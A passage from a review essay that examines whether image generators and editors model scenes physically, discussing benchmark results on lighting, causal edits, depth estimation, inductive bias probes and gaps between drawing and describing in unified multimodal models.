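| FLUX.1 Kontext | 48.9 | 53.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 58.3 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

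All three editors could draw many effects that they failed to infer on their own. Similarly, Guo and Xu's editor was much better at following a correct depth map than at deriving one from the request. Describing the result in the prompt helped more with some kinds of effect than others. The causality scores of FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit rose by 24 and 17 points, but their scores for light propagation, reflection and refraction rose by at most 7 points, and one of them fell. A user can write in a sentence that a shelf should collapse, but can hardly specify where every edge of a shadow should lie.

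More detailed prompts also damaged the rest of the picture. Pu and colleagues used peak signal-to-noise ratio to measure how well each editor preserved the area outside the edit. Bagel's ratio fell from 28.4 to 15.2 decibels, which means its squared error grew roughly twentyfold. Rasal and colleagues found the same tension with stronger guidance.

### A lamp switched on and off

For some edits, a photograph can show the correct result. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) introduced the 3DLP benchmark, which has 1,000 pairs of photographs of indoor scenes. Each pair shows the same view, once with a round bulb on a floor stand switched on and once with it off. An editing model receives one photograph and has to produce the other.

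An editor may reasonably choose a brighter bulb than the real one, or change the exposure as a photographer would. Küchler and colleagues therefore assume that a correct edit has the form

generated picture with lamp on = C · L + K · picture with lamp off

where L is the light that the real lamp adds at each pixel, C is the strength of the generated lamp, and K is the change in exposure. C and K have one value for each colour channel. Dividing the lamp-on picture by the lamp-off picture gives a ratio E at each pixel, and for a correct edit

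E(generated) = C · E(real) + K − C

To ignore C and K, the error measure first standardises the ratios:

S(E) = (E − median of E) / MAD(E)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their median. The standardised intensity error (SIE) is the average of |S(E real) − S(E generated)| over all pixels and colour channels.

For example, three spots on a wall might have real ratios of 5, 3 and 2. Their median is 3 and their MAD is 1, so the standardised values are 2, 0 and −1. An editor that makes the lamp twice as strong and keeps the exposure the same gets ratios of 9, 5 and 3. Their median is 5 and their MAD is 2, so the standardised values are again 2, 0 and −1, and the error is zero. If the editor makes the spot nearest the lamp too dark, so that the ratios are 7, 5 and 3, the standardised values are 1, 0 and −1, and the error is 1/3.

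The low-frequency error (LFE) compares how light fades across surfaces in the real and generated results. It takes M, the strength of the local change in E, standardises it to get S(M), and averages |S(M real) − S(M generated)|. The average covers only pixels where M is below its 80th percentile in both the real and the generated ratio, which excludes sharp edges. When the edit switches the lamp off, both measures divide the lamp-off picture by the lamp-on picture instead.

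| Editor | SIE, lamp on | LFE, lamp on | SIE, lamp off | LFE, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.813 | 1.641 | 0.769 | 1.651 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.882 | 1.641 | 0.871 | 1.652 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.239 | 1.772 | 0.982 | 1.656 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 1.571 | 1.710 | 1.303 | 1.691 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 1.747 | 1.775 | 2.136 | 1.797 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.336 | 1.933 | 1.887 | 1.734 |

Lower scores are better, and each score covers only the 80 per cent of pictures with the lowest error. Küchler and colleagues dropped the rest to exclude cases in which an editor had misunderstood the task. But they found that every editor performed the task in more than 80 per cent of pictures, so some of the excluded pictures probably contained real lighting errors.

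Küchler and colleagues divided each scene into six bands by the amount of light received from the lamp, and every editor's intensity error rose steadily from the brightest band to the dimmest. They suggest that errors accumulate when light travels far and bounces off several surfaces. A network that had only learned to brighten the area around a bulb would show the same pattern, so it would be useful to compare the editors with a simple program that brightens pixels according to their distance from the bulb in the picture.

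Some of the details are harder to explain that way. Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 left other lights in the room largely unchanged and cast new shadows, many of them in the right places. FLUX.2 Max, however, switched the lamp off but left the shadows that the staircase had cast in its light, and none of the editors correctly lit a glass cabinet full of glasses. When the editors switched the lamp on, their results differed most in mirrors and least in the bright highlights that the lamp produced.

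### The right kind of effect in the wrong amount

The two benchmarks seem to disagree. GPT-Image-1.5 led most categories of PICABench, but on 3DLP it had the largest errors of the six editors when switching the lamp on and the second largest when switching it off. Pu and colleagues conclude that physically realistic editing is still far off, while Küchler and colleagues find the best editors "remarkably consistent with real-world physics".

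Part of the explanation is that PICABench tests whether an effect looks right, while 3DLP measures its amount at every pixel. Küchler and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could replace the measurement by showing two such models a real lamp-on photograph and a generated one and asking which had the more realistic lighting. When the generated picture came from FLUX.2 Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the real photograph only 24.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 only 28.0 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For GPT Image 1.5, which had much larger errors, they picked the real photograph 65.9 and 67.6 per cent of the time. Gemini's rate for Nano Banana Pro was similar, at 65.7 per cent. Networks trained to detect physical errors may have a related weakness, which *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) examines with rendered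 pictures that each break one physical rule.

Han and colleagues' pictures of the sun and the pole show a similar difference between coarse and exact rules. A yes-or-no question such as "does the vase cast a shadow away from the window?" tests a coarse rule, and an editor can pass it with a shadow 1.5 times as long as the geometry requires. On 3DLP, every misplaced pixel of that shadow would count as an error.

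The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Switching on a visible lamp is a single, familiar edit, while PICABench includes collapsing structures and changes of season. For these, there is often no single correct picture and, as Sung, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *DOMINO*, no photograph of the outcome. The best editors can therefore be good at relighting a room and still often miss other changes that should happen in a scene.

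### Edits that break physics

*PhyEditBench* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference pictures from videos. Each of its 238 real cases has four frames of a process such as pouring, breaking or melting. An editor has to produce a later frame from an earlier one, either going one stage at a time or jumping straight to the end. GPT-4o rates the result from 1 to 10 on preservation, instruction following, physical plausibility and image quality, and the score is a weighted average of these ratings.

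ChronoEdit came first with 8.51. It builds on a video generator and treats the original and edited pictures as the first and last frames of a clip. Seedream 4.0 scored 8.47, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 8.23, and Gemini 2.5's image model, the first Nano Banana, scored 6.51. Most editors did worse when going straight to the end than when editing a single stage.

Another 35 cases state a rule that contradicts experience, and the editor has to draw what would follow from it. Guo and colleagues included them because a network might otherwise succeed by relying on patterns in its training data, such as knives always cutting apples. Scores on these cases fell to 6.95 for Seedream 4.0 and 7.04 for GPT-Image-1.5, as one would expect if both relied partly on such patterns, but rose to 7.07 for Gemini 2.5.

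The altered cases differ from the normal ones in more than the rule. They start from generated pictures and have no real outcome to compare with, and there are only 35 of them. The judge, GPT-4o, is also fallible. Its rankings of physical plausibility had a correlation of at most 0.56 with those of human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A better design would pair each altered case with a normal one that used the same starting picture and differed only in the rule.

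### Editors released later in 2026

Such tests are still hard for newer editors. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 58 editing systems on 1,000 cases. A case counts as solved only if the picture gets full marks for following the instruction, preserving the rest of the image and looking plausible. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst came first, solving 56.6 per cent of all cases and 69.0 per cent of those about the effects of an action. Nano Banana Pro, released by Google in November 2025, solved 54.6 per cent overall and 71.0 per cent of the cases about effects.

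GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst also solved 72.0 per cent of the cases labelled "counterfactual". The label has a different meaning here from Pearl's. In some of these cases the model must show what would happen if a familiar fact were false, while in others it must produce an impossible object or correct one.

Other results from 2026 suggest gradual improvement. *MIEScore* (2026), which evaluates edits that combine several source pictures, ranks GPT-Image-2 highest on edits that require physical understanding. *PhysEditBench* (2026), a different benchmark from Guo and colleagues' similarly named one, has editors turn a photograph of a room into maps of depth and of surface properties. GPT-Image-2.0's depth maps were more accurate than GPT-Image-1.5's but less accurate than those of specialised depth estimators. The original PICABench and 3DLP results do not include these newer editors, so they cannot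 show whether the errors in the amount of light have shrunk.

### Consistency that training supplies directly

Good results on these benchmarks are harder to interpret if an editor learned from pictures of the same scene before and after a change. *CrimEdit* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a version of SDXL on photographs of scenes with and without an object. For removal, the network receives the photograph with the object and learns to produce the one without it. The target picture also lacks the object's shadow and reflection, so the loss directly penalises leaving them behind. For insertion, the network receives the background with the object pasted in and learns to add the missing shadow and reflection.

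CrimEdit then applies classifier-free guidance, with the opposite task in place of the empty prompt:

removal: (1 + w) · ε̂(remove) − w · ε̂(insert)
insertion: (1 + w) · ε̂(insert) − w · ε̂(remove)

During insertion, users can adjust w to control the strength and extent of the object's shadow. In a real scene, the light, the object and the ground fully determine the shadow. An adjustable shadow suggests that the network has learned shadow as an effect it can apply at any strength, which is useful for photo editing but weaker than calculating the shadow from the scene.

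The training pairs can also come from a complete 3D model. *SceneForge* (Li, Wicks and colleagues, 2026) changes objects in digital rooms, updates whatever depends on them, such as visibility and support, and renders the room before and after. Its single-camera collection has 13,419 examples of object removal from 2,358 rooms, and adding such examples to an editor's training improved its removals. *Seeing vs. Knowing* (2026) does something similar for moving, rotating and resizing objects, with 36,388 rendered pairs. In both cases, graphics software computes the consequences of each change, and the editor learns to reproduce the results.

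An editor trained this way can still form a model of scenes. Learning to predict the results of thousands of changes may well be a better way to form one than learning to denoise separate photographs. But the editor's success is then weak evidence about what a model can learn from separate photographs alone. That success may also be limited to the kinds of change in the training data. To check this, an editor trained only on removing objects could be tested on moving a lamp, which changes shadows throughout the room.

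Training on pairs does not easily produce a high score either. Pu and colleagues made 105,085 before-and-after pairs from the first and last frames of generated videos. Fine-tuning on them raised Qwen-Image-Edit's PICABench score from 58.3 to 62.1 per cent and FLUX.1 Kontext's from 48.9 to 50.6. FLUX.1 Kontext improved most on reflection, while Qwen-Image-Edit improved most on deformation and almost as much on reflection. When Pu and colleagues instead fine-tuned FLUX.1 Kontext on 400,000 pairs from real videos, its score fell to 47.0.

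The leading commercial editors may have been trained on pairs of photographs with a lamp on and off, but nobody outside the companies knows how many. Küchler and colleagues mention an earlier relighting project that used 600 such pairs of its own.

### Who works out the consequences?

An editing system can also get a consequence right because a language model worked it out in words. Sung and colleagues built such a system around a Qwen image editor without changing its weights. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture and how they affect one another, predicts what the requested change will cause, and writes a plan listing what should change and what should stay. It checks the plan before the editor draws anything. If the request is to remove a chair with books and a cup on it, the plan has to specify where the books and the cup end up.

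The test used 151 sequences of real actions, such as extending a slit in a cup and then pouring water into it, with every stage photographed. The main measure was an automatic score for consistency with real-world knowledge. The editor alone scored 3.97. It scored 4.40 with the written plan, and 4.56 when the plan's sentences were also tied to regions of the picture. Replacing the small planning model with GPT-6 Astra raised the score to 4.73. The image network was the same throughout, so the gains came from the planning and regional guidance. A separate score for physical realism rose only from 9.48 to 9.61, perhaps because it was already near the top of its scale.

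Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that the main bottleneck is reasoning before the drawing starts. If the closed commercial systems contain planners, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, their PICABench results may reflect the planner's knowledge of physics at least as much as the image network's. A planner could explain less of the results on Küchler and colleagues' benchmark. It can write that the lamp will brighten the wall and cast the chair's shadow to the left, but a few sentences cannot give the brightness of every patch of wall. The image network has to supply most of this detail, so Nano Banana Pro's low errors on this benchmark are better evidence than the PICABench results that an image network contains usable information about a room's layout and light.

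Even then, we can't tell from the finished picture whether the network calculated each shadow from the positions of the lamp and the furniture or matched parts of the room to similar lamplit rooms in its training data. Finding out would require intervening on the activations. Preserving the rest of the scene is even weaker evidence, since an editing model receives the original picture as input and can copy most of it.

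## Fifth criterion: what was learned supports new inferences

A network meets the fifth criterion if it can use what it learned from making images to answer questions it wasn't originally trained to answer, with little or no extra training. In the example of the pole and its shadow, one such question is how high the sun is. If the shadow is 2 long, the pole is 1 high and the sun is at a horizontal distance of 4, the sun must be 2 above the pole's top, because h1 = l1 × h2 / l2. A network that has learned how the three lengths are related should need few examples to answer this, while one that has learned only what such pictures look like would have to learn it as a new skill.

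The number of examples matters because almost any large network can learn to estimate the sun's height from enough labelled pictures, regardless of its earlier training. With only a few pictures, many different functions fit the labels, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It starts from a proposed world model that assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The simplest version has five steps:

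1. Invent a question whose answer depends only on the state, by giving every state a random answer of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples of this question.
3. Record the copy's answers for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented questions, starting from the original model each time.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

The answers in step 3 were random, so no single answer is right or wrong and only the pattern matters. Each copy should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state, while its answers to two inputs with different states should match only about half the time. One score measures the first pattern, how well the model respects states, and another measures the second, how well it distinguishes them. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that always answers 0 respects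 states perfectly but distinguishes none.

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of later positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state is continuous and consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues compared fine-tuned copies of the transformer with a simple model that received the true state. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

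They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not even include the distance. When a simple method that averaged the two most similar known states made the predictions, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

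The transformer probably does not compute these formulas, because a search of this kind always returns some formula, even for predictions whose errors follow no pattern. But the transformer clearly did not extend the few forces it was given in the way Newton's law requires.

In Othello, the transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but the model tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves does not require telling those boards apart. An image generator could similarly treat different scenes alike if they produce the same pixels.

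A model's original training can help with new questions even if the model scores low on the probe. The trained Othello transformer scored about the same as one that started from random weights on respecting board states (0.703 against 0.708), and lower on distinguishing them (0.624 against 0.843). But when both were fine-tuned in the ordinary way to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer reached 96 per cent accuracy and the other 75 per cent.

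### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Even after training, a linear function recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot accurately compute the distance r, let alone 1/r².

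Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. What the transformer learned then depended on how many earlier positions it received. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. With a short one, it represented forces, as Newton did. In Newton's mechanics two positions are enough, because over a small time step Δt

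r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t) / ‖r(t)‖³ · Δt²

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass.

Accurate prediction therefore does not determine which description of the orbits a network learns. A probe's result also depends on which world model it tests for. A network that represented orbits as ellipses would fail a test for forces, even though an ellipse describes an orbit compactly and accurately.

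### Running the probe on an image generator

The probe does not require sequences. For an image generator, the state could be an object's distance from the camera, with ten possible values. An experimenter would render rooms that each contain one object, varying its size, shape and colour independently of its distance. They would randomly assign each distance the answer yes or no, then train a copy of the generator on 100 of these pictures to turn a picture white for yes and black for no. They would repeat this with 100 sets of random answers.

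Two kinds of pairs would be especially informative. A stool and a wardrobe that are both two metres away look very different but have the same state, so each copy should give them the same answer. A one-metre chair at two metres and a two-metre chair at four metres are equally tall in the picture but have different states, so their answers should match only about half the time. A generator that grouped objects by their height in the picture would show the opposite pattern. (The rooms would have to contain enough other clues, such as a visible floor, to settle the distance.)

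Because the answers are invented, no training picture could have contained them. Running the same test on a network with random weights, and on a recognition network such as DINOv2, would show how much of the result comes from learning to generate images.

### Vision Banana

An experiment at Google resembles this design but uses real quantities. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) continued training Nano Banana Pro on its original data, with a small share of vision tasks mixed in. The tasks included outlining objects and estimating distances and surface orientations. The resulting model, Vision Banana, gives every answer as an image.

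To train the model to answer in metres, a program first converts each distance d to a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

Two metres becomes 0.31, four metres 0.49 and twenty metres 0.89. The program then turns this number into a colour on a fixed path from black to white that passes through several bright colours. After Vision Banana generates its image, the program reverses both steps to recover the metres. For surface orientation, the three components of the direction a surface faces become the amounts of red, green and blue.

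All the depth examples came from rendering engines, and none of the training pictures came from the collections used for testing. The scores below are the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Depth Anything 3, a specialised depth estimator, also received information about the camera's optics.

| Test collection | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
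|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE, indoor scenes | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Vision Banana's average error on surface orientation was 18.9 degrees over four collections, compared with 19.6 for the specialised model Lotus-2. Both leads depend on DIODE's indoor scenes; without them, the specialised model would be ahead on average in each comparison. Vision Banana also did poorly on depth in nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, scoring 0.643 compared with 0.840 for another specialised model, UniK3D. Still, a single model came close to the best specialised systems on several different tasks.

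The extra training hardly affected Vision Banana's ability to make pictures. People preferred its output to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5 per cent of the time for pictures made from prompts and 47.8 per cent of the time for edits.

Researchers had already made a depth estimator, Marigold, in 2024 by fine-tuning a diffusion image generator, and Lotus and Lotus-2 followed. Di, Wang and Xie (2026) note in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* that such systems need training for a specific task or changes to the architecture. Gabeur and colleagues add that these systems lose the original model's generality, which Vision Banana keeps. On NYUv2's photographs of rooms, the error in surface orientation was 20.9 degrees for Marigold, 17.8 for Vision Banana and 16.9 for Lotus-2.

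### What the extra training supplied

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had internal representations for visual understanding, which "only needed to be unlocked". But the extra training used vision tasks with correct answers, so it may have taught the model some of what the tests measured. Other parts of its earlier training, such as learning from captions, may also have contributed.

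The missing control is the same extra training on a model that never learned to generate images. Researchers could train a recognition network with a decoder attached, and a network with random weights, on between a hundred and a million of the labelled pictures. If the generator needed far fewer labels than either to reach a given accuracy, learning to generate would be the likely reason. If the recognition network did equally well, the result would show only that training on many pictures helps. That is quite possible, since DINOv2's activations gave better depth estimates than Stable Diffusion's.

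The closest match to such a control in Gabeur and colleagues' results is DepthLM, a vision-language model trained to estimate distances. On the three datasets that were new to both models, Vision Banana averaged 0.939 and DepthLM 0.851, even though DepthLM also received information about the camera's optics. This favours the generator, but the two models also differ in their training data and in how they give their answers.

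An open replication gives a better idea of how much the labels matter. In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two FLUX.2 models on 2.1 to 3.8 million pairs of pictures, including some ordinary generation and editing examples. The larger model's error in surface orientation on NYUv2 was 19.9 degrees when its training included no pictures from the test collections. The error fell to 13.5 degrees when they added training pictures from some of those collections and excluded regions without valid labels from the loss. This improvement suggests that much of a tuned model's accuracy can come from the labels rather than from what the generator had already learned.

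Tests without extra training avoid this problem. Jadon and colleagues list two methods that leave the weights of Qwen-Image-Edit unchanged. After a correction to the axes of the output, the methods had errors of 20.2 and 20.5 degrees on the same photographs, slightly better than Marigold. At least one generator could therefore already draw fairly accurate maps of surface orientation. On a different task, outlining the object a question refers to, Di and colleagues found that Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 without extra training. Vision Banana scored 79.3, under somewhat different conditions and with a language model rewriting the questions.

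Even the questions in these tests may not be new. Di and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can check whether a commercial generator was trained on related examples. Depth maps and maps of surface orientation are also common on the web, so a generator may have learned them from captioned pictures as one more style of image. Questions with invented answers would exclude this possibility.

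### New viewpoints

Drawing a familiar scene from a new viewpoint is also an inference, because the new picture has to fit the old one. *WorldAgents* (Erkoç, Dai and Nießner, 2026) uses unmodified image generators, including FLUX.2 and the first Nano Banana, to build rooms that a viewer can explore. It adds one view at a time:

1. A vision-language model, called the director, describes what the next view should contain.
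2. A separate network, AnySplat, builds a 3D reconstruction from the views accepted so far.
3. A program renders this reconstruction from the new camera position, leaving gaps where no earlier view showed the scene.
4. The image generator fills the gaps.
5. Another vision-language model, called the verifier, rejects the result if it looks wrong or makes the reconstruction worse.

Erkoç and colleagues conclude that image generators have a grasp of 3D worlds. However, AnySplat supplies the geometry wherever the new view overlaps with old ones, so the generator only has to continue walls, floors and furniture plausibly from the edges of a gap. When the generator worked from just the earlier pictures and a text prompt, without the director, the verifier or the rendered view, the rooms were blurry. The full system raised the image quality score from 0.60 to 0.89 and the prompt matching score from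 19.1 to 26.8, but neither score measures geometry.

The camera's path also makes the task easier. Each step turns the camera by a fixed angle to the right or left and adds a small random change. When a camera only turns on the spot, how far the objects still in view shift in the image doesn't depend on their distance. A stronger test would move the camera sideways, so that near objects shift more than far ones, and compare the generator's unaided picture with the correct view.

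### New moments

In *Can Image Models Imagine Time?*, Wu and Huang (2026) tested whether generators can keep a scene consistent as it changes. Their benchmark, ImageTime, has 750 prompts, each describing an action such as pouring milk into a glass. The generator has to draw four stages of the action as four panels in a single image. The same bottle and glass should appear in every panel, and the bottle should empty as the glass fills. GPT-5.5 scored the results from 0 to 10.

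| Generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 7.86 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 7.45 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 7.16 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 6.10 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 5.41 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5.32 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 4.98 |
| SDXL | 1.57 |

SDXL scored low mostly because it failed to produce four separate panels. Even the best generators sometimes repeated a stage, showed the final state too early, or left the source full after pouring. Several weaker generators did reasonably well on visual quality but much worse on motion, order and cause.

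Wu and Huang describe ImageTime as a test of behaviour, not direct evidence of an internal world model. GPT Image 2's lead may also be partly due to how they built the benchmark. They made trial pictures with this generator and rewrote 170 prompts that had led to obvious mismatches, which may have removed some difficulties specific to it. Since most of the actions are familiar, a generator could reproduce many of them from picture sequences in its training data. Cases in which something blocks the action are more informative, because the usual sequence is then wrong. The scores of the second and third generators in the table fell more on these cases than GPT Image 2's did.

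### Generated images as an aid to reasoning

If a generator's pictures reflect how scenes work, drawing should help a model solve problems, much as a sketch helps a person. In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Bagel, a unified multimodal model, which both answers questions about images and generates them. They fine-tuned versions of Bagel to reason in different ways. One drew the situation after each step, another described it in words or symbols, and a third reasoned in words without explicitly tracking it.

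Drawing helped on four kinds of puzzle:

- predicting where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper
- following a ball as it bounces off walls
- keeping track of objects as someone adds, removes or recolours them
- working out how a stack of cubes looks from another side

For the folded paper, the version that drew needed less than a quarter of the training examples to reach about the same accuracy as the version that described. For the cubes, more than half of the drawn views had the right shape, while almost none of the views described in symbols did. Drawing also gave better results on some questions about camera positions in real scenes.

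Drawing did not help with mazes or with Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Put simply, intermediate pictures cannot reduce the uncertainty about the next reasoning step by more than the smaller of two quantities: the information the pictures carry about the state, and the information the step needs from it. A position in a 5 × 5 maze takes only log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits to specify, which a few words can hold. The model did not need the words, since small networks could read the position almost perfectly from the activations of the version that never stated it.

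The smaller number of training examples needed suggests that Bagel's earlier training on images taught it something about symmetry that carried over to folded paper. But pictures may simply be a more convenient format for this puzzle. Repeating the fine-tuning on a model not previously trained to generate images would distinguish between these explanations.

### Recombining familiar parts and extending a rule

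A scene can be new because it combines familiar values in a new way, or because its values lie outside the range of the training pictures. The second case is a much harder test. Suppose a network has seen the pole, with h2 = 1, and three positions of the sun:

| Sun's distance l1 | Sun's height h1 | Shadow l2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

The combination l1 = 4 and h1 = 4 is new, although both values are familiar. The shadow should be 1 long. A network would get this right if it had learned that raising the sun from 2 to 4 halves the shadow. If it had instead learned that raising the sun from 2 to 4 shortens the shadow by 0.5, it would draw a shadow 1.5 long.

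Now suppose the sun sinks to h1 = 0.5 at l1 = 4. The shadow should be 8 long, four times as long as any in the training pictures. Even if the network has learned the correct lengths at this distance for heights of 2 and 4, which are 2 and 1, extending a straight line through them gives only 2.75. To get 8, the network needs something equivalent to the ratio l1/h1. Han and colleagues' small generators missed such exact rules even within the range of their training pictures.

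Most of the results on new inferences concern recombination. Vision Banana's test photographs show ordinary rooms and streets, and ImageTime's prompts mostly describe everyday actions. Vafa and colleagues' solar systems were new but came from the same range of masses and orbits as the training data. Di and colleagues tested generators on Japanese comics, where Nano Banana Pro outlined objects far better than the best specialised system (55.9 against 18.0). Comics look very different from photographs, but outlining objects in them does not require extending a rule about scenes.

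The cube stacks come closest to a test of extension. On stacks of size six, larger than any in the fine-tuning examples, drawing still gave Bagel an advantage of about 10 per cent over describing. But Bagel may have seen stacks that large in its earlier training. It is hard to know which scenes any large generator's training pictures don't cover, because web photographs surely include some low suns and very long shadows. Small generators trained from scratch on rendered scenes avoid this problem, because the experimenter chooses all their training pictures.

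## When one model can draw a scene but not describe it, or the reverse

People who can draw a chair half hidden by a table can usually also say which is nearer. An image generator may have only one of these abilities. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposes that generative models learn to produce expert-looking output without the understanding a person would need to produce it. The hypothesis holds for a task if a person whose output is as good as the model's scores clearly higher than the model on a test of understanding.

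"The Generative AI Paradox" tested understanding in two ways, by asking models to pick the right answer from several candidates and by asking them questions about generated output. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated better answers than people did but was worse than people at picking the right one.

The evidence on pictures was weaker, because no single model did both jobs. Midjourney drew the pictures, CLIP and OpenCLIP matched pictures with captions, and BLIP-2, Bard and BingChat answered the questions. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100 to about 69 per cent when the wrong candidates were hard to tell from the right one, but this drop is not evidence about Midjourney. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that the average person would draw worse than Midjourney. Midjourney's raw accuracy at following prompts was lower than the matching models' accuracy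 at choosing the right candidate.

### One question, two kinds of answer

Unified multimodal models such as Bagel allow a fairer test, because the same model both describes and draws. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions that a model can answer in words or in an image. For example, the model might have to name the person who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or draw him. In the counting questions, it might see three ducks and two birds and have to swap the numbers. GPT-5-mini judged the answers and agreed with people on 92 per cent of a sample of 200.

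| Model | Category | Right in words (%) | Right in an image (%) | Right in both (%) | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | World knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| Bagel | Counting | 17.0 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 84.9 |
| Bagel | Following editing instructions | 59.2 | 75.7 | 46.4 | 57.4 |
| Bagel | Reasoning | 35.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 87.1 |
| GPT-Image-1 | World knowledge | 95.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 44.5 |
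| GPT-Image-1 | Counting | 25.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Following editing instructions | 95.7 | 90.4 | 86.2 | 20.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Reasoning | 73.0 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 53.3 |

The gap score runs from 0 to 100. GPT-Image-1 had the smallest overall gap reported, 50.6, while Bagel's was 71.5. To calculate the score, Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate one ability for answering in words and another for answering in images, allowing for the difficulty of each. If D is the size of the difference between the two abilities, the score simplifies to

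gap = 100 × kD / (1 + kD), with k = exp(2(f − s))

where f is the share of questions the model gets wrong in both forms and s is the share it gets right in both. The factor k has a large effect. With D = 1, a model that fails both ways on 80 per cent of questions and succeeds both ways on 5 per cent has a gap of 82. If those two shares are swapped, the gap is 18, although the abilities differ by the same amount. GPT-Image-1 failed both ways on 72 per cent of the counting questions, so its high score there partly reflects that it could hardly do the task at all.

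The shares of right answers are easier to interpret. If Bagel's successes in words and in images were unrelated, it would get 0.882 × 0.585, or 51.6 per cent, of the world-knowledge questions right both ways. The actual figure was 52.2. Knowing that Bagel answered a question correctly in words therefore hardly helps to predict whether it will draw the answer correctly. (With scores this high, the overlap could only have been between 46.7 and 58.5 per cent, so the test is not very sensitive.)

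GPT-Image-1's results on reasoning were different. It drew the right answer to 70 per cent of the questions it answered correctly in words, but to only 19 per cent of the others. Drawing and writing from the same knowledge would explain this, but so would some questions being easier than others in both forms. It is also unclear whether a single network produced both kinds of answer, because in the published examples GPT-5-mini wrote the words and GPT-Image-1 drew the pictures.

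Bagel scored almost the same on drawing world knowledge as FLUX.1-dev (57.1) and Qwen-Image (57.8), which Wang, Chen and colleagues tested only as generators. Bagel's ability to answer questions therefore seems to have added little to its pictures. It also scored below FLUX.1 Kontext, a dedicated editor, on PICABench.

### Facts that stay on one side

If a model used the same knowledge to draw and to describe, teaching it a new fact through one ability should also change the other. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this by teaching three models to swap related objects, such as cameras and microwaves. Training Bagel and OmniGen2 to give the new names for pictures changed their answers but hardly changed their drawings. Training Show-o to draw the swapped objects changed its drawings but not its answers.

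The two abilities may still share one store. Naming goes from picture to word and drawing from word to picture, and a network can learn one direction without the other, even within language. Berglund and colleagues, cited by West and colleagues, found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Bagel's result is also harder to interpret because its training included standard data for both tasks, which may have reinforced the old associations. That data was included because training Bagel on one task alone destroyed its ability to do the other.

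In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment with 350 invented facts of seven kinds, such as the number on the jersey of someone called Arvenbrock. During training, the prompt "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey" came with a picture of a jersey with a 10 on it, and no text mentioned the number. After training, they asked the models to draw the jersey and, separately, to state its number without seeing a picture.

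| Model | Right in an image, average (%) | Right in words, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
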